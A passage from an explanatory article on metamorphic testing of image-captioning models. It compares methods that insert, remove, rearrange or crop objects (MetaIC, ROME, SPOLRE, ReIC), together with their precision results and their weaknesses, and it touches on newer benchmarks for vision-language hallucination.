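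MetaIC positions the new object by overlap, measured as the share of an existing object's box that the new object's box covers. It makes four versions of each insertion, with no overlap, up to 15%, 15% to 30%, and 30% to 45%. The overlap with the largest object in the photograph must fall within the chosen range, and the overlap with each other object must not exceed that range's upper limit. MetaIC tries random positions until one works for the heaviest overlap. It then slides the new object along a line from the centre of the largest object through that position, using binary search to find the other three positions.

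### One more object in the caption

MetaIC has two output relations. Let O(i) be the object set of the caption for the source image i, and let i′ be the follow-up image with an object of class o added. The first relation is

O(i′) = O(i) ∪ {o}

The second requirement concerns singular and plural. The inserted class must be singular if the original caption didn't name it, and plural if it did. Any other class that both captions name must keep its singular or plural form.

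In one violation of the first relation, the system described a bird pasted beside some elephants as a person in a garment. In a violation of the second, the tester added one cow to an image of dogs running on a beach, and the caption mentioned two cows.

Yu and colleagues combined 1,000 backgrounds with 1,000 objects at four levels of overlap, which gave 4,000 pairs of images for each of six systems. The right-hand columns of this table are for their comparison test, which required identical captions. Its four alterations came from DeepTest, a 2018 tool for testing self-driving software.

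| System | Published | MetaIC: confirmed / reported | MetaIC precision | DeepTest: confirmed / reported | DeepTest precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show, Attend and Tell | 2015 | 3,781 / 3,854 | 98.1% | 746 / 1,968 | 37.9% |
| Oscar, base | 2020 | 2,650 / 2,895 | 91.5% | 380 / 1,964 | 19.3% |
| Oscar, large | 2020 | 2,516 / 2,743 | 91.7% | 348 / 1,953 | 17.8% |
| VinVL, base | 2021 | 2,284 / 2,594 | 88.0% | 672 / 2,257 | 29.8% |
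| VinVL, large | 2021 | 2,165 / 2,527 | 85.7% | 402 / 2,130 | 18.9% |
| Microsoft Azure | Commercial service | 3,429 / 3,548 | 96.6% | 597 / 1,498 | 39.9% |
| Total | | 16,825 / 18,161 | 92.6% | 3,145 / 11,770 | 26.7% |

The table combines all four levels of overlap and all four alterations.

MetaIC's first relation alone exposed 16,293 of the 16,825 confirmed pairs. The singular and plural rule added 741 reports, and people confirmed 532 (72%) of them. Overlap between objects had little effect on the number of confirmed pairs, which was 4,180 with no overlap and 4,307 with the most, but it could change the type of error. When a horse stood near a black bear with little or no overlap, Show, Attend and Tell misidentified the horse as a bear. With more overlap it misidentified both animals as sheep, and with the most it misidentified the bear as a horse.

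Human checkers found an error in 70% of the pairs that MetaIC generated, and in all but 120 of these the error was in the caption of the altered image. The systems were evidently much better at describing real photographs than images with pasted objects, and many of the errors were failures to mention the new object. The later ROME paper, also by Yu and colleagues, notes that both Azure and Show, Attend and Tell often ignored objects that looked out of place. The checkers could count such an omission as an error because they followed COCO's instructions for captions, which are to describe all the important parts of a scene. Checkers who thought a good captioner may ignore a badly pasted object would confirm fewer errors.

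### Why identical captions are the wrong demand

DeepTest's alterations were mild, but about half of the captions changed (11,770 of 24,000), and only about a quarter of the changed pairs contained an error. In most of the others, the system had described the picture in a different but acceptable way. The number of reports therefore depends largely on how often a system rewords its captions. VinVL's base model had about 50% more reports than Azure (2,257 against 1,498) but only 13% more confirmed errors.

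Still, the difference in precision overstates the advantage of comparing objects. If at least 70% of MetaIC's pairs contain an error, a tester could report every pair without looking at the captions and reach a precision of at least 70%. For Show, Attend and Tell, this would give at least 94.5%, so a precision of 98.1% is little better than reporting every pair. For VinVL's large model the figure is 54%, so a precision of 85.7% does show that the relation picks out errors. DeepTest's pairs contain far fewer known errors, at least 13%, so any relation would have had lower precision on them. Yu and colleagues didn't compare object sets on the blurred and brightened pictures, which would have made the experiment fairer.

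### Tracing and using the errors

Yu and colleagues also examined the intermediate outputs of two of the systems. Show, Attend and Tell produces an attention map for each word, showing which part of the picture influenced it. When it called the horse a bear, the map for "bear" covered both animals. Oscar first locates objects and then writes a sentence about them. After MetaIC inserted a giraffe into a photograph of some horses, the first stage drew a box for the giraffe that overlapped heavily with the horses, and the caption mentioned a couple of giraffes. In another picture the boxes were accurate but the caption left out a bowl on a frisbee, so the error probably arose in the second stage.

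The same comparison can expose mistakes in human captions. If a system names a dog both before and after an insertion, there probably is a dog in the photograph. Yu and colleagues checked whether the human caption in COCO's training data also mentioned that object, or something in the same broad category. Among 6,662 cases covering ten classes, they found 151 faulty human captions, or about 2%. One had "at" for "cat", another called a frisbee a slice of pizza, and a third said there was no image. The check misses any mistake that the captioning system repeats. ROME later exposed 219 errors in human captions, using captions from a newer model, OFA.

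Further training on the failed images, with corrected captions, also improved the base Oscar model. Its score on CIDEr, a standard measure of similarity to human captions, rose from 137.6 to 141.1, slightly above the large model's 140.0. ROME's images raised it nearly as much, to 140.8. Neither comparison includes a model that had the extra training without the new images, so some of the gain may come from longer training.

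### Taking objects away

Inserting an object often produces an implausible scene. Yu and colleagues therefore removed objects instead in ROME (2023), and people rated the resulting images as far more natural. ROME deletes the area an object occupies and uses an inpainting network called LaMa to fill the gap to match the surroundings. LaMa does worse on large gaps, so ROME never removes the largest object.

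One photograph can give many tests, because ROME can remove a second object from an image that has already lost one and compare any two versions. Suppose a photograph has n removable objects. In any comparison each of them is in one of three positions: visible in both images, visible only in the first, or missing from both. This gives 3ⁿ combinations. In 2ⁿ of them no object is visible only in the first image, so the two images are the same. The number of useful pairs is therefore

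3ⁿ − 2ⁿ

which is 19 for three objects and 6,305 for eight. The experiments removed at most two objects from any photograph and produced 9,250 pairs from 226 photographs.

In the example that Yu and colleagues use to introduce the method, the source caption is "A zebra standing in the field with a cat". The tester removes the cat, and the object set should shrink from {zebra, cat} to {zebra}. If A is the object set before the removal and B the one after it, the basic demand is

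B ⊆ A

In words, the new caption may not name anything that the old one didn't. If the removed cat was the only one, a second relation also forbids the new caption to mention a cat:

B ⊆ A without the removed class

### Why a subset is safer than equality

An equality relation for the same test would require B to be exactly A without the cat. Any pair that satisfies this also satisfies B ⊆ A, so the subset relation is weaker. It is also safer, because a caption names only the objects that stand out and may omit others, such as a small bird in the field.

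| Named before | Named after the cat is gone | Is the new caption acceptable? | Equality | B ⊆ A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra, cat, bird | Zebra, bird | Yes | Passes | Passes |
| Zebra, cat, bird | Zebra | Yes, the bird is minor | Violation | Passes |
| Zebra, cat | Zebra, bird | Yes, the bird was there all along | Violation | Violation |
| Zebra, cat | Zebra, dog | No | Violation | Violation |
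| Zebra, cat, bird | Zebra, cat, bird | No | Violation | Passes |
| Zebra, cat | Nothing but a field | No | Violation | Passes |

The equality relation flags all three bad captions but also two good ones. The subset relation flags only one good caption but misses two bad ones, although ROME's second relation catches the caption that still mentions the cat.

As a rough estimate, suppose a system mentions a minor object with probability p, independently in each caption. Equality gives a false alarm when exactly one of the two captions mentions the object, which has probability 2p(1 − p). The subset relation gives one only when the second caption alone mentions it, which has half that probability, p(1 − p). With p = 0.5, the false alarm rates are 50% and 25% for one such object, and 88% and 58% for three, so even the subset relation is unreliable for a system that picks minor details at random.

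Removing the cat also makes the remaining false alarm more likely than calculated above, because the bird becomes more noticeable and a good captioner has more reason to mention it. One fix is to caption the source image several times and let A contain every object named in any of those captions. Insertion has the opposite problem, since the new object draws attention away from minor ones. MetaIC could allow for that by requiring the new caption to name the inserted object and forbidding only classes that are neither old nor inserted.

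ROME's rules are stricter than the simple subset, however. Its first relation also requires that any class missing from the new caption be one that the tester removed. If the tester removes the only cat, the rules again amount to equality, because the new caption must mention the same classes as the old one, except for the cat. ROME is more lenient only if other objects of the same class remain. If one of several vases is removed, for instance, the caption may keep or drop its mention of vases.

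### What ROME found

Yu and colleagues tested five systems with ROME. People confirmed 9,121 of its 10,242 reports, a precision of 89.1%.

| System | Confirmed / reported | Precision | First relation alone | Second relation alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show, Attend and Tell (2015) | 2,320 / 2,683 | 86.5% | 97.1% | 78.4% |
| Oscar (2020) | 1,824 / 1,979 | 92.2% | 97.3% | 89.2% |
| VinVL (2021) | 1,673 / 1,891 | 88.5% | 93.7% | 85.4% |
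| OFA (2022) | 1,634 / 1,794 | 91.1% | 96.6% | 88.8% |
| Microsoft Azure | 1,670 / 1,895 | 88.1% | 93.3% | 84.7% |

These figures are better evidence for the relations than MetaIC's. Only about 20% of ROME's pairs contained a confirmed error, so a tester couldn't have reached 89% by reporting every pair.

The first relation has high precision even though its second clause treats every unexplained omission as a violation. This is partly because a pair counted as confirmed if either caption contained any error. Misclassified objects made up 41% of the errors, omissions 34%, wrong quantities 23% and wrong actions 2%. ROME doesn't compare quantities or actions, so people must have noticed those errors while inspecting pairs ROME had reported for another reason.

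Yu and colleagues also took 100 images that had caused errors in the five systems and uploaded them to Microsoft PowerPoint and Facebook. PowerPoint's automatic description was wrong for 46 of them, and Facebook's was wrong or missing for 57. Most failures in both products were omissions, such as leaving out a dog. These aren't error rates for ordinary photographs, because the images were chosen from those that had already caused errors in other systems.

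A second team got much worse results from ROME. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *SPOLRE*, ran it on 200 randomly chosen COCO photographs and seven systems, and confirmed only 435 of 654 reports (66.5%). On OFA, precision was 64.9% instead of 91.1%. They blame gaps that LaMa filled badly and the removal of objects that weren't the focus of the picture. For example, removing a skier's backpack left the caption unchanged, but removing the skier changed it. Their version of MetaIC reached 85.7% without overlap, close to the original figures. ROME's precision therefore seems to depend heavily on which photographs the tester starts with.

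### Moving objects around

SPOLRE itself leaves the objects in the picture and rearranges them. Liu and colleagues argue that a living room with a couch and a chair is still that after the couch has moved. SPOLRE shifts, rotates, scales or mirrors one object at a time. All four are affine changes, but they act on the outline of a single object instead of on the whole image. If c is the centre of the object, a point x on its outline moves to

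x′ = A(x − c) + c + b

| Change | Matrix A | Shift b |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | Identity | Random, within the frame |
| Rotation | Rotation by a random angle | 0 |
| Scaling | The same random factor in both directions | 0 |
| Mirroring | (−1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0 |

An object that spans columns 100 to 250 of a picture 640 pixels wide can move at most 100 pixels left or 390 right.

The whole procedure has five steps:

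1. A segmentation network labels the regions of the photograph. SPOLRE selects objects that appear both among these regions and in the human caption.
2. LaMa removes the other objects, so that SPOLRE can obtain a complete outline even for something that was partly hidden.
3. SPOLRE applies random changes to the outlines and stacks them on the outline map of the background.
4. A diffusion model called PITI paints a new picture from this map.
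5. The system under test captions the new picture, and SPOLRE compares the objects in the caption with those in the human caption of the original photograph.

Because of the fourth step, the affine change applies only to the outlines. PITI repaints every pixel, including the background, so a couch's colour or texture may change.

The fifth step differs from MetaIC and ROME, which compare two outputs of the same system. If G is the set of objects that SPOLRE takes from the human caption and B is the set in the new caption, the requirement is

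G ⊆ B

SPOLRE also compares quantities if the new caption gives a definite number. The method is close to an ordinary labelled test with altered pictures, because it needs a human caption for every photograph. Metamorphic testing usually tries to avoid that requirement, and Liu and colleagues list a version without human captions as future work. SPOLRE's subset relation is also the reverse of ROME's basic one, which forbids the new caption to add an object. SPOLRE forbids it to leave one out, so a caption that names everything correctly but also mentions a television that isn't there passes.

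SPOLRE made ten layouts from each of 200 photographs and five pictures from each layout, 10,000 pictures in all. Across seven systems, people confirmed 31,544 of its 34,430 reports, a precision of 91.6%.

| System | Published | Confirmed / reported | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| VinVL | 2021 | 4,825 / 5,356 | 90.1% |
| OFA | 2022 | 3,934 / 4,150 | 94.8% |
| BLIP | 2022 | 2,957 / 3,654 | 80.9% |
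| GIT | 2022 | 4,913 / 5,297 | 92.8% |
| ViT-GPT2 | 2022 | 5,174 / 5,488 | 94.3% |
| BLIP-2 | 2023 | 3,505 / 3,931 | 89.2% |
| Microsoft Azure | Commercial service | 6,236 / 6,554 | 95.2% |

Omissions made up 53% of the errors, misclassified objects 38% and wrong numbers 9%. Azure omitted objects most often.

It's unclear how many of these errors come from moving objects. A captioner that never mentions the chair will fail on the original photograph as well as on all 50 altered versions. Liu and colleagues give no error count for the original photographs, so we can't subtract the errors that were already there.

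Liu and colleagues also tested each kind of change separately, and the results add to the doubt. For each kind, they made 1,000 pictures and collected captions from all seven systems. Translation exposed 2,317 errors, rotation 2,360, scaling 2,280 and mirroring 2,447. They conclude that none of the four is redundant. But mirroring exposed the most errors even though it usually doesn't make an object harder to recognise. The simplest explanation is that most errors came from something all four tests shared, such as the repainting, or omissions the systems would have made anyway. A tester could check this by having PITI repaint the original outlines without moving anything.

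Layout may still have had some effect. The error rate was 34% with one change per picture and 45% in the main experiment, which combined several changes. The higher rate could also be because more changes made the pictures look worse.

Rearranging objects preserves only the part of a caption's meaning that covers which objects are present and how many. If the dog moves from under the table to on top of it, any caption that mentions the dog's position has to change. SPOLRE doesn't check positions, so these changes cause no false alarms, but it also can't detect a caption that puts the dog in the wrong place.

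### The same tests on current models

The captioning systems in these experiments date from 2015 to 2023, and multimodal language models have since overtaken them. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) compared image descriptions by models released between 2017 and 2025. The older models did much worse on film scenes that required some common sense than on COCO photographs, while multimodal language models did about equally well on both. On 100 photographs that had never been online, the newer models came close to human performance and OFA was clearly worse. The error counts from MetaIC, ROME and SPOLRE are therefore a poor guide to how often a current model would fail. The methods still apply, and researchers now use them with better image editors.

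Many recent tests ask about one object at a time instead of collecting captions. A caption may leave out a bird because it is a minor detail, but the question "Is there a bird in this image?" has only one right answer. This avoids having to decide whether the objects in one caption should equal those in another or be a subset of them. However, the tester has to think of every object worth asking about, including absent ones that the model might report.

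BEAF, a 2024 benchmark, gives a model the same question before and after an object is removed from an image. *A Survey of State of the Art Large Vision Language Models* (2025) lists its four measures as true understanding, ignorance, stubbornness and indecision. If the question is whether the image contains a cat and the edit removes the only one, true understanding means answering "yes" and then "no". Ignorance means getting both answers wrong, and stubbornness means giving the same answer twice. Indecision means changing the answer about an object that the edit left alone. A single accuracy figure would not distinguish these behaviors, and a model that always answers "yes" would still get half of the questions about removed objects right.

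In *Causal-HalBench*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) combine removal with insertion by replacing an object with one that rarely occurs in that setting, for instance a skier with a bear. They then ask whether the image contains each of three things: an object that is still there, such as the skis, the new object, and an absent object that often accompanies the one they removed. The correct answers are "yes", "yes" and "no". They made 1,387 altered images from 757 COCO photographs. The results below show the percentage of correct answers from four open models before and after the replacement.

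| Model | Object still there | Absent companion | New object missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT 8B | 90.9 → 86.4 | 81.1 → 82.2 | 6.8 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 82.8 → 79.2 | 94.8 → 95.0 | 14.4 |
| Kimi-VL A3B | 91.0 → 85.6 | 75.2 → 85.4 | 7.4 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 89.8 → 86.6 | 78.1 → 80.9 | 14.9 |

When an object was removed, all four models became slightly worse at finding the objects that remained, by three to five points. Xu and colleagues attribute this to learned associations, such as the one between people and skis. Part of the drop could come from editing that damaged the remaining objects, although they discarded poor images by hand. Kimi-VL also wrongly reported absent objects that usually appear with the original object, in about 25% of cases while the original was visible and about 15% after its removal. Editing damage is a harder explanation to apply to this change. Kimi-VL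 had apparently been reporting some objects because they usually appear with others in the image.

Newer models don't always do better at such questions. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites ROME as a forerunner and takes some of its questions from BEAF. On questions about whether an object exists, the hallucination rate was 9.5% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 14.0% for its successor, Qwen3-VL-8B.

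A tester can also measure how much the probabilities of a model's answers change. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) uses total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. It is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if all the probability moves to other answers. After the ducks were edited out of a picture, a model's judgement of the statement "Children running near ducks" shifted by 0.996. A large shift is correct here, but the example comes from a selection of cases with large shifts, so it doesn't show how often models respond this strongly.

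*What Do They See?* (2026) applies removal to driving models. For a scene with N detected objects, it produces N images, each with one object missing. It fills the gaps realistically so that a changed output reflects the missing object and not a strange-looking patch. Tian and colleagues filled the gaps with a flat colour when they tested classifiers.

### How much should a description change?

Object sets give every noun equal weight, but removing a fishing rod from a picture can change what the picture is about, while removing a cushion rarely does. Wen, Madinei and Eckstein (2026), in *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description*, measured this difference using people as the standard. They removed three to six objects from each of 307 photographs, one at a time, producing 1,306 altered images. Two people checked each removal. They then asked 19 models, including Claude Opus 4.6,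 GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to describe each picture in one sentence, and asked 227 people to do the same. No person saw two versions of the same scene.

Each model described every picture five times. Another network turned each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The importance of an object o is then

importance(o) = 1 − average similarity between the descriptions with o and those without it

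where the average covers all 25 combinations of one sentence from before and one from after. If the similarity averages 0.9 when the cushion goes and 0.6 when the fishing rod goes, their scores are 0.1 and 0.4, and the rod is the critical object. Using five sentences reduces the effect of random rewording, which ruined the test for identical captions.

The 19 models chose the same critical object as people in 57% to 65% of scenes. Two groups of people agreed with each other in 73%, and random guessing would give about 25%. The gap between models and people remained when Wen and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different inpainting network and with different ways of measuring similarity.

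The models' descriptions depended more than people's did on large, central and high-contrast objects, and less on whether a person was in the scene. In one photograph, removing a fishing rod made people reinterpret the equipment beside it as a pile of rubbish. None of the 19 models treated the rod as the critical object, and their descriptions depended more on a large white bird. Wen and colleagues found that models could often infer the missing object from what was left.

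That complicates ROME's rule that a removed class must disappear from the caption. A description that still mentions fishing after the rod is removed may be a sensible inference from a tackle box, but one that describes the rod itself is a hallucination. Some models did describe removed objects as if they were still there, although Wen and colleagues don't report how often. A change in similarity can't distinguish inference from hallucination, because the description stays much the same in both cases. A tester would also have to check the object set or ask the model whether the image contains a rod.

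## What should a caption say after the whole image is cropped, stretched or rotated?

Cropping can remove an object from a photograph without leaving a gap to fill. If a dog is on the left and a sofa is on the right, and the tester keeps only the left half, the new caption should still mention the dog but not the sofa. Xie and colleagues built ReIC, a method for testing captioning systems, on this idea. It crops, stretches or rotates the whole photograph instead of editing individual objects.

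Changing the whole image avoids some odd results. When Xie and colleagues ran the older methods, MetaIC put an elephant in the sky, and ROME removed a cat's body but left its head. The older methods also need labels, which people normally add by hand. MetaIC needs a box around every object in the original photograph, and ROME needs each object's outline and class. ReIC needs only the photograph, but the software then has to locate the things the caption mentions.

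### Finding the objects in the caption

ReIC captions the source image and extracts the nouns from the caption. It then runs an object detector and looks for a box whose label matches each noun. It compares nouns with labels using FastText, which scores how similar their meanings are, and WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words from general to specific and shows, for example, that a man is a kind of person.

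In one example, the caption mentions a laptop computer and a beer. The detector finds the laptop, but it labels the beer "drink", and the tools fail to match the two words. ReIC then locates the beer by covering parts of the picture:

1. It covers one of the detector's boxes in three ways: by blurring it, by filling it with black, and by inpainting it with LaMa, as ROME does.
2. It runs the system under test on all three copies.
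3. If none of the three captions mentions beer, it records that box as a possible position of the beer.
4. It repeats this for every other box. If one recorded box contains another, it discards the larger one.

This method can locate an object even when the caption misnames it. If the system calls a cat a dog, the detector will find no dog, but covering the cat should make the word "dog" disappear. However, a word can disappear for other reasons. Covering a plate might make the system stop mentioning the fork beside it, and ReIC would then put the fork in the wrong place. Requiring the word to be missing from all three captions reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. The method is also expensive to use with a paid captioning service, because a photograph with ten boxes needs thirty extra captions.

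Xie and colleagues measured what each part contributes by leaving it out. These are the results for cropped COCO photographs captioned by Show, Attend and Tell, with each object counted separately.

| Version of ReIC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 89.4% | 74.7% |
| Without matching the detector's labels | 77.3% | 62.2% |
| Without covering boxes | 89.1% | 51.5% |
| Counting only identical words as a match | 65.6% | 77.1% |

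Without the covering step, ReIC can't locate many of the objects and misses the errors that involve them. Matching only identical words causes many false alarms, because if one caption says "man" and the other says "person", they count as different objects. For VinVL, matching this way lowered precision on cropped images from 81.9% to 53.2%.

### How much of each object is left

Xie and colleagues based the limits for the three transformations on preliminary experiments:

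- Cropping keeps a rectangle that must be larger than the average object the detector found.
- Stretching works along one axis and must leave at least 0.6 of the picture in the frame, so the largest possible stretch is by a factor of 1/0.6, or about 1.67.
- Rotation stops at 30 degrees either way.

The limit on cropping is by far the loosest. If the average object covers a tenth of the picture, a crop may remove almost nine tenths of the picture.

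To decide whether an object is still there, ReIC compares two masks, grids of zeros and ones that are the same size as the source image. The mask L is 1 inside the object's box and 0 elsewhere. The mask T is 1 for every pixel that survives the transformation and 0 for the rest. The retain ratio is the share of the object's pixels that survive:

r = Σ(L × T) / ΣL

Here L × T multiplies the masks pixel by pixel, so the numerator counts the object's surviving pixels. Read literally, the published formula is wrong because it multiplies the two totals instead, giving (ΣL × ΣT) / ΣL. ΣL cancels and leaves ΣT, the number of surviving pixels in the whole picture, which is the same for every object.

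ReIC counts an object as retained if its retain ratio is at least 0.9, and as gone if the ratio is 0.2 or less. It doesn't check objects in between, because they are ambiguous. Suppose an object's box starts at column 150 and ends just before column 250, and the tester crops the picture from the right without changing its height.

| Columns kept | Columns of the object kept | Retain ratio | Status |
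|---|---|---|---|
| Below 240 | 90 of 100 | 0.9 | Retained |
| Below 200 | 50 of 100 | 0.5 | Ambiguous |
| Below 170 | 20 of 100 | 0.2 | Gone |

If the picture is 480 pixels high, the published formula gives 240 × 480 = 115,200 for the top row, so a threshold between 0 and 1 would not work.

### Three rules for the new caption

Let S be the object set of the source caption and F that of the follow-up caption. ReIC divides S into R (retained), A (ambiguous) and D (gone), then applies three rules:

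1. Every retained object must appear in the new caption: R ⊆ F.
2. No object that has gone may appear in it: D ∩ F = ∅.
3. If every object in the source caption is retained, the two captions must name the same objects: if A and D are both empty, F = S.

After a crop, the caption may reasonably name objects that the original caption left out. The remaining objects fill more of the frame, so a cup that was a minor detail may now be worth mentioning.

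The equality rule makes no such allowance, although stretching also enlarges objects. In one of Xie and colleagues' examples, the caption mentions a chair only after the transformation, and they count this as an omission in the original caption. That is fair if any good caption of the original would include the chair, but if the chair was a minor detail, both captions are acceptable. ROME has the same problem with minor objects.

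### Should an object that is one-fifth visible count as gone?

The most debatable setting in ReIC is its visibility threshold of 0.2, because a caption that names an object below the threshold breaks a rule. CAM2's *Image Labeling Guidelines*, mostly copied from the 2007 instructions for the PASCAL collection of photographs, offer some precedent by telling people not to label an object if less than 10–20% of it is visible. But 0.2 is at the top of that range. Someone who drew the line at 10% would label an object that is 15% visible, while a caption that mentioned it would break ReIC's rule. The guidelines also cover only what to leave unlabelled, and don't imply that a person who recognises the object and names it has made a mistake.

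When only a fifth of an object is left, whether people can recognize it depends largely on which fifth. Almost anyone could name a giraffe from the top fifth, which shows its head, but the four thin legs in the bottom fifth are harder to identify. The ratio is also based on the object's bounding box rather than its outline, so the remaining part may be mostly background.

Captioning systems can sometimes name a product correctly from a fragment of its label. Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025), in *It's trained by non-disabled people*, tested captions of household products photographed by blind and low-vision people. In one photo, only "Tid" and "DS" were visible on the label, and both GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly named Tide Pods. None of the four models tested could fill in the name on a partly visible container of Sprite. A rule against naming partly visible objects would penalise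 the correct Tide Pods captions but not the failures to name Sprite.

A stricter tester could count an object as gone only when nothing of it is left. Objects with a small part left would then become ambiguous, so the tester would lose some tests but get no new false alarms. The upper threshold is easier to justify, since a dog that has lost a tenth of its box is nearly always still recognisable.

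### Choosing which crops to use

Most possible crops cut through something and leave ambiguous objects. ReIC therefore generates many candidates and selects a few of them. For rotation it tries every whole degree from −30 to 30. For cropping it picks ten top-left corners and combines each with the possible bottom-right corners. The score for choosing the first follow-up image is

number of objects gone − number of ambiguous objects

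Suppose the caption names a man, a basketball and a hoop. A crop scores 1 if it removes the hoop and keeps the man and the basketball whole, −1 if it cuts the hoop in half, and 0 if it trims only a thin strip of wall. Without the first term, trimming the strip would score as high as removing the hoop, and the tests would barely change the picture.

For the next images, ReIC also favors candidates that differ from the images it has already selected. The difference between two candidates is 1 minus their intersection over union, the measure that detector tests use to compare boxes. If one crop keeps the left 60% of a picture and another keeps the right 60%, they share 20% of the picture and together cover all of it, so the difference is 0.8. Crops of the left 60% and the left 50% differ by only about 0.17. For each candidate, ReIC takes the smallest difference from any image already selected,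 puts that difference and the ambiguity score on a common scale, and adds them.

Xie and colleagues measured the effect of the ambiguity score by comparing ReIC with a version that picked the first image at random and chose the other two only because they were different. They used 300 photographs with three follow-up images each. The totals for Show, Attend and Tell are below, with the simpler version's total on the left of each arrow.

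| Transformation | Ambiguous objects | Objects that ReIC can check | Reported violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping | 1,234 → 352 | 986 → 1,868 | 245 → 529 |
| Stretching | 1,158 → 139 | 1,062 → 2,081 | 315 → 667 |
| Rotation | 1,225 → 102 | 995 → 2,118 | 261 → 607 |

Reports more than doubled, mostly because there were more objects to check. For cropping, the share of checkable objects that led to a report rose only from 25% to 28%. The simpler version is also a weak baseline, because choosing images only for being different favours drastic crops. Choosing all three at random might have done better.

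Rewarding difference had a smaller effect. Compared with using the ambiguity score alone, it raised the number of distinct objects involved in violations by 4% for cropping and 18% for rotation. This still helps, because a developer learns little more from three reports about the same missing hoop than from one.

### Errors in five captioning systems

Xie and colleagues took 300 photographs each from COCO and PASCAL and made three follow-up images per photograph for each transformation. They tested Show, Attend and Tell, Oscar, VinVL, OFA and Microsoft's Azure service, which gave 27,000 pairs of captions. Three graduate students inspected the caption pairs, including those that had passed, so the study could measure recall as well as precision. These are the results on COCO, counting a pair once even if several objects broke a rule.

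| System | Cropping: precision / recall | Stretching: precision / recall | Rotation: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show, Attend and Tell | 92.7% / 77.2% | 92.5% / 85.6% | 97.4% / 83.2% |
| Oscar | 90.2% / 74.5% | 91.5% / 86.5% | 93.2% / 89.9% |
| VinVL | 83.0% / 82.0% | 90.8% / 90.2% | 95.3% / 90.1% |
| OFA | 81.3% / 74.1% | 84.1% / 90.6% | 89.5% / 88.7% |
| Microsoft Azure | 87.7% / 86.4% | 91.1% / 92.3% | 93.4% / 90.8% |

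The inspectors found errors in 24% to 43% of the pairs, depending on the system and transformation. Reporting every pair would have given a precision of at most 43%, so the rules do pick out errors. ReIC needs no labels on the photographs and reaches about the same precision as the original MetaIC and ROME experiments. Some of the remaining false positives come from the word-matching tools.

ReIC's recall figures may be too high. Xie and colleagues count an error as missed when two captions break the output relation and ReIC doesn't report it. If a system calls a rhino an elephant in both captions, the relation holds, so the mistake may not count as missed. However, they also describe recall as covering the errors in all the pairs, which would include such mistakes.

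Testing found about an eighth more errors, counted by object, on PASCAL photographs than on COCO photographs. Xie and colleagues suggest that this is because developers mainly train and validate captioning systems on COCO. VinVL, however, had slightly fewer errors on PASCAL. Still, a tester who uses only photographs from the training collection will probably overrate most systems.

They also sorted the errors that the four systems other than Azure made on COCO. Omissions, such as a bathtub that was still in view but missing from the new caption, made up 76%. Misclassified objects, such as a book called a box, made up 20%. The remaining 4% were fabrications, in which the new caption named something that the transformation had removed.

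About 41% of these errors were in the captions of the original photographs, where MetaIC exposed hardly any. ReIC is therefore better at exposing mistakes about ordinary pictures, which matter more to users than mistakes about pictures with pasted objects. But four fifths of the errors in the original captions were omissions, so the count depends on which objects the inspectors thought a caption had to mention.

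### Why cropping exposes more fabrications

In one fabrication, the new caption mentioned a vase that the transformation had removed, perhaps because a flower was still visible. Across the four systems, cropping exposed 140 fabrications, stretching 52 and rotation 22. Xie and colleagues attribute this difference to cropping's greater flexibility. Their counts of objects missing from the transformed images support a simple version of that explanation.

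| | Cropping | Stretching | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show, Attend and Tell: objects gone | 338 | 84 | 40 |
| Show, Attend and Tell: fabrications | 49 | 18 | 6 |
| Fabrications per 100 objects gone | 14.5 | 21.4 | 15.0 |
| VinVL: objects gone | 400 | 105 | 37 |
| VinVL: fabrications | 24 | 10 | 5 |
| Fabrications per 100 objects gone | 6.0 | 9.5 | 13.5 |

A system can fabricate an object in this sense only if the transformation has removed that object from the image, and cropping removes far more objects than the other transformations do. Rotation mainly trims the corners and edges, where whole objects are rare. Per object removed, cropping led to no more fabrications than the other transformations, and for VinVL it led to fewer. The counts for rotation are too small to show that rotation itself encourages fabrication. Crops are the best choice for a tester looking for fabrications because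 they give a system the most chances to make one.

Better systems made far fewer misclassifications but not always fewer fabrications. Show, Attend and Tell made 429 misclassifications and 73 fabrications, while OFA made 122 and 57. VinVL, which is older than OFA, made only 39 fabrications. A system that has learned which objects usually appear together may name more things correctly but still add a vase to a caption about flowers when the image doesn't show one.

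### More usable photographs, but fewer errors per image

MetaIC needs a photograph with room for another object, and ROME needs one with a removable object, but ReIC can crop any photograph. Xie and colleagues ran all three methods on the same 300 COCO photographs, with at most three follow-up images per photograph. The last two columns give the number and share of follow-up images that led to a confirmed error.

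| Method | Usable photographs | Follow-up images | Show, Attend and Tell | VinVL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReIC, cropping | 300 | 900 | 292 (32%) | 200 (22%) |
| ReIC, stretching | 300 | 900 | 320 (36%) | 277 (31%) |
| ReIC, rotation | 300 | 900 | 302 (34%) | 263 (29%) |
| MetaIC | 46 | 121 | 116 (96%) | 58 (48%) |
| ROME | 256 | 654 | 131 (20%) | 86 (13%) |

Xie and colleagues emphasise the totals, on which ReIC is clearly ahead. The totals measure how many errors a tester can find with a fixed set of photographs. That matters when photographs are scarce, as they may be for a medical or industrial system, or when nobody has labelled them. On PASCAL, where people have labelled fewer objects, ROME could use only 150 of the 300 photographs and MetaIC only 60.

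For a tester who has plenty of labelled photographs and can give MetaIC more of them, the number of errors per follow-up image matters more. On COCO, MetaIC had a much higher rate than ReIC, and with Show, Attend and Tell, nearly every inserted object led to an error. On PASCAL, the rates for VinVL were nearly the same, with errors on 32% of MetaIC's images and 30% of ReIC's stretched ones.

The number of errors per image doesn't measure how useful those errors are. Part of MetaIC's lead comes from unrealistic pictures, and a system that fails to mention an elephant in the sky may still describe real elephants correctly. An ordinary crop could easily pass for a real photograph. The two methods also expose different mistakes, since MetaIC can't test whether a system names objects that are no longer in the image.

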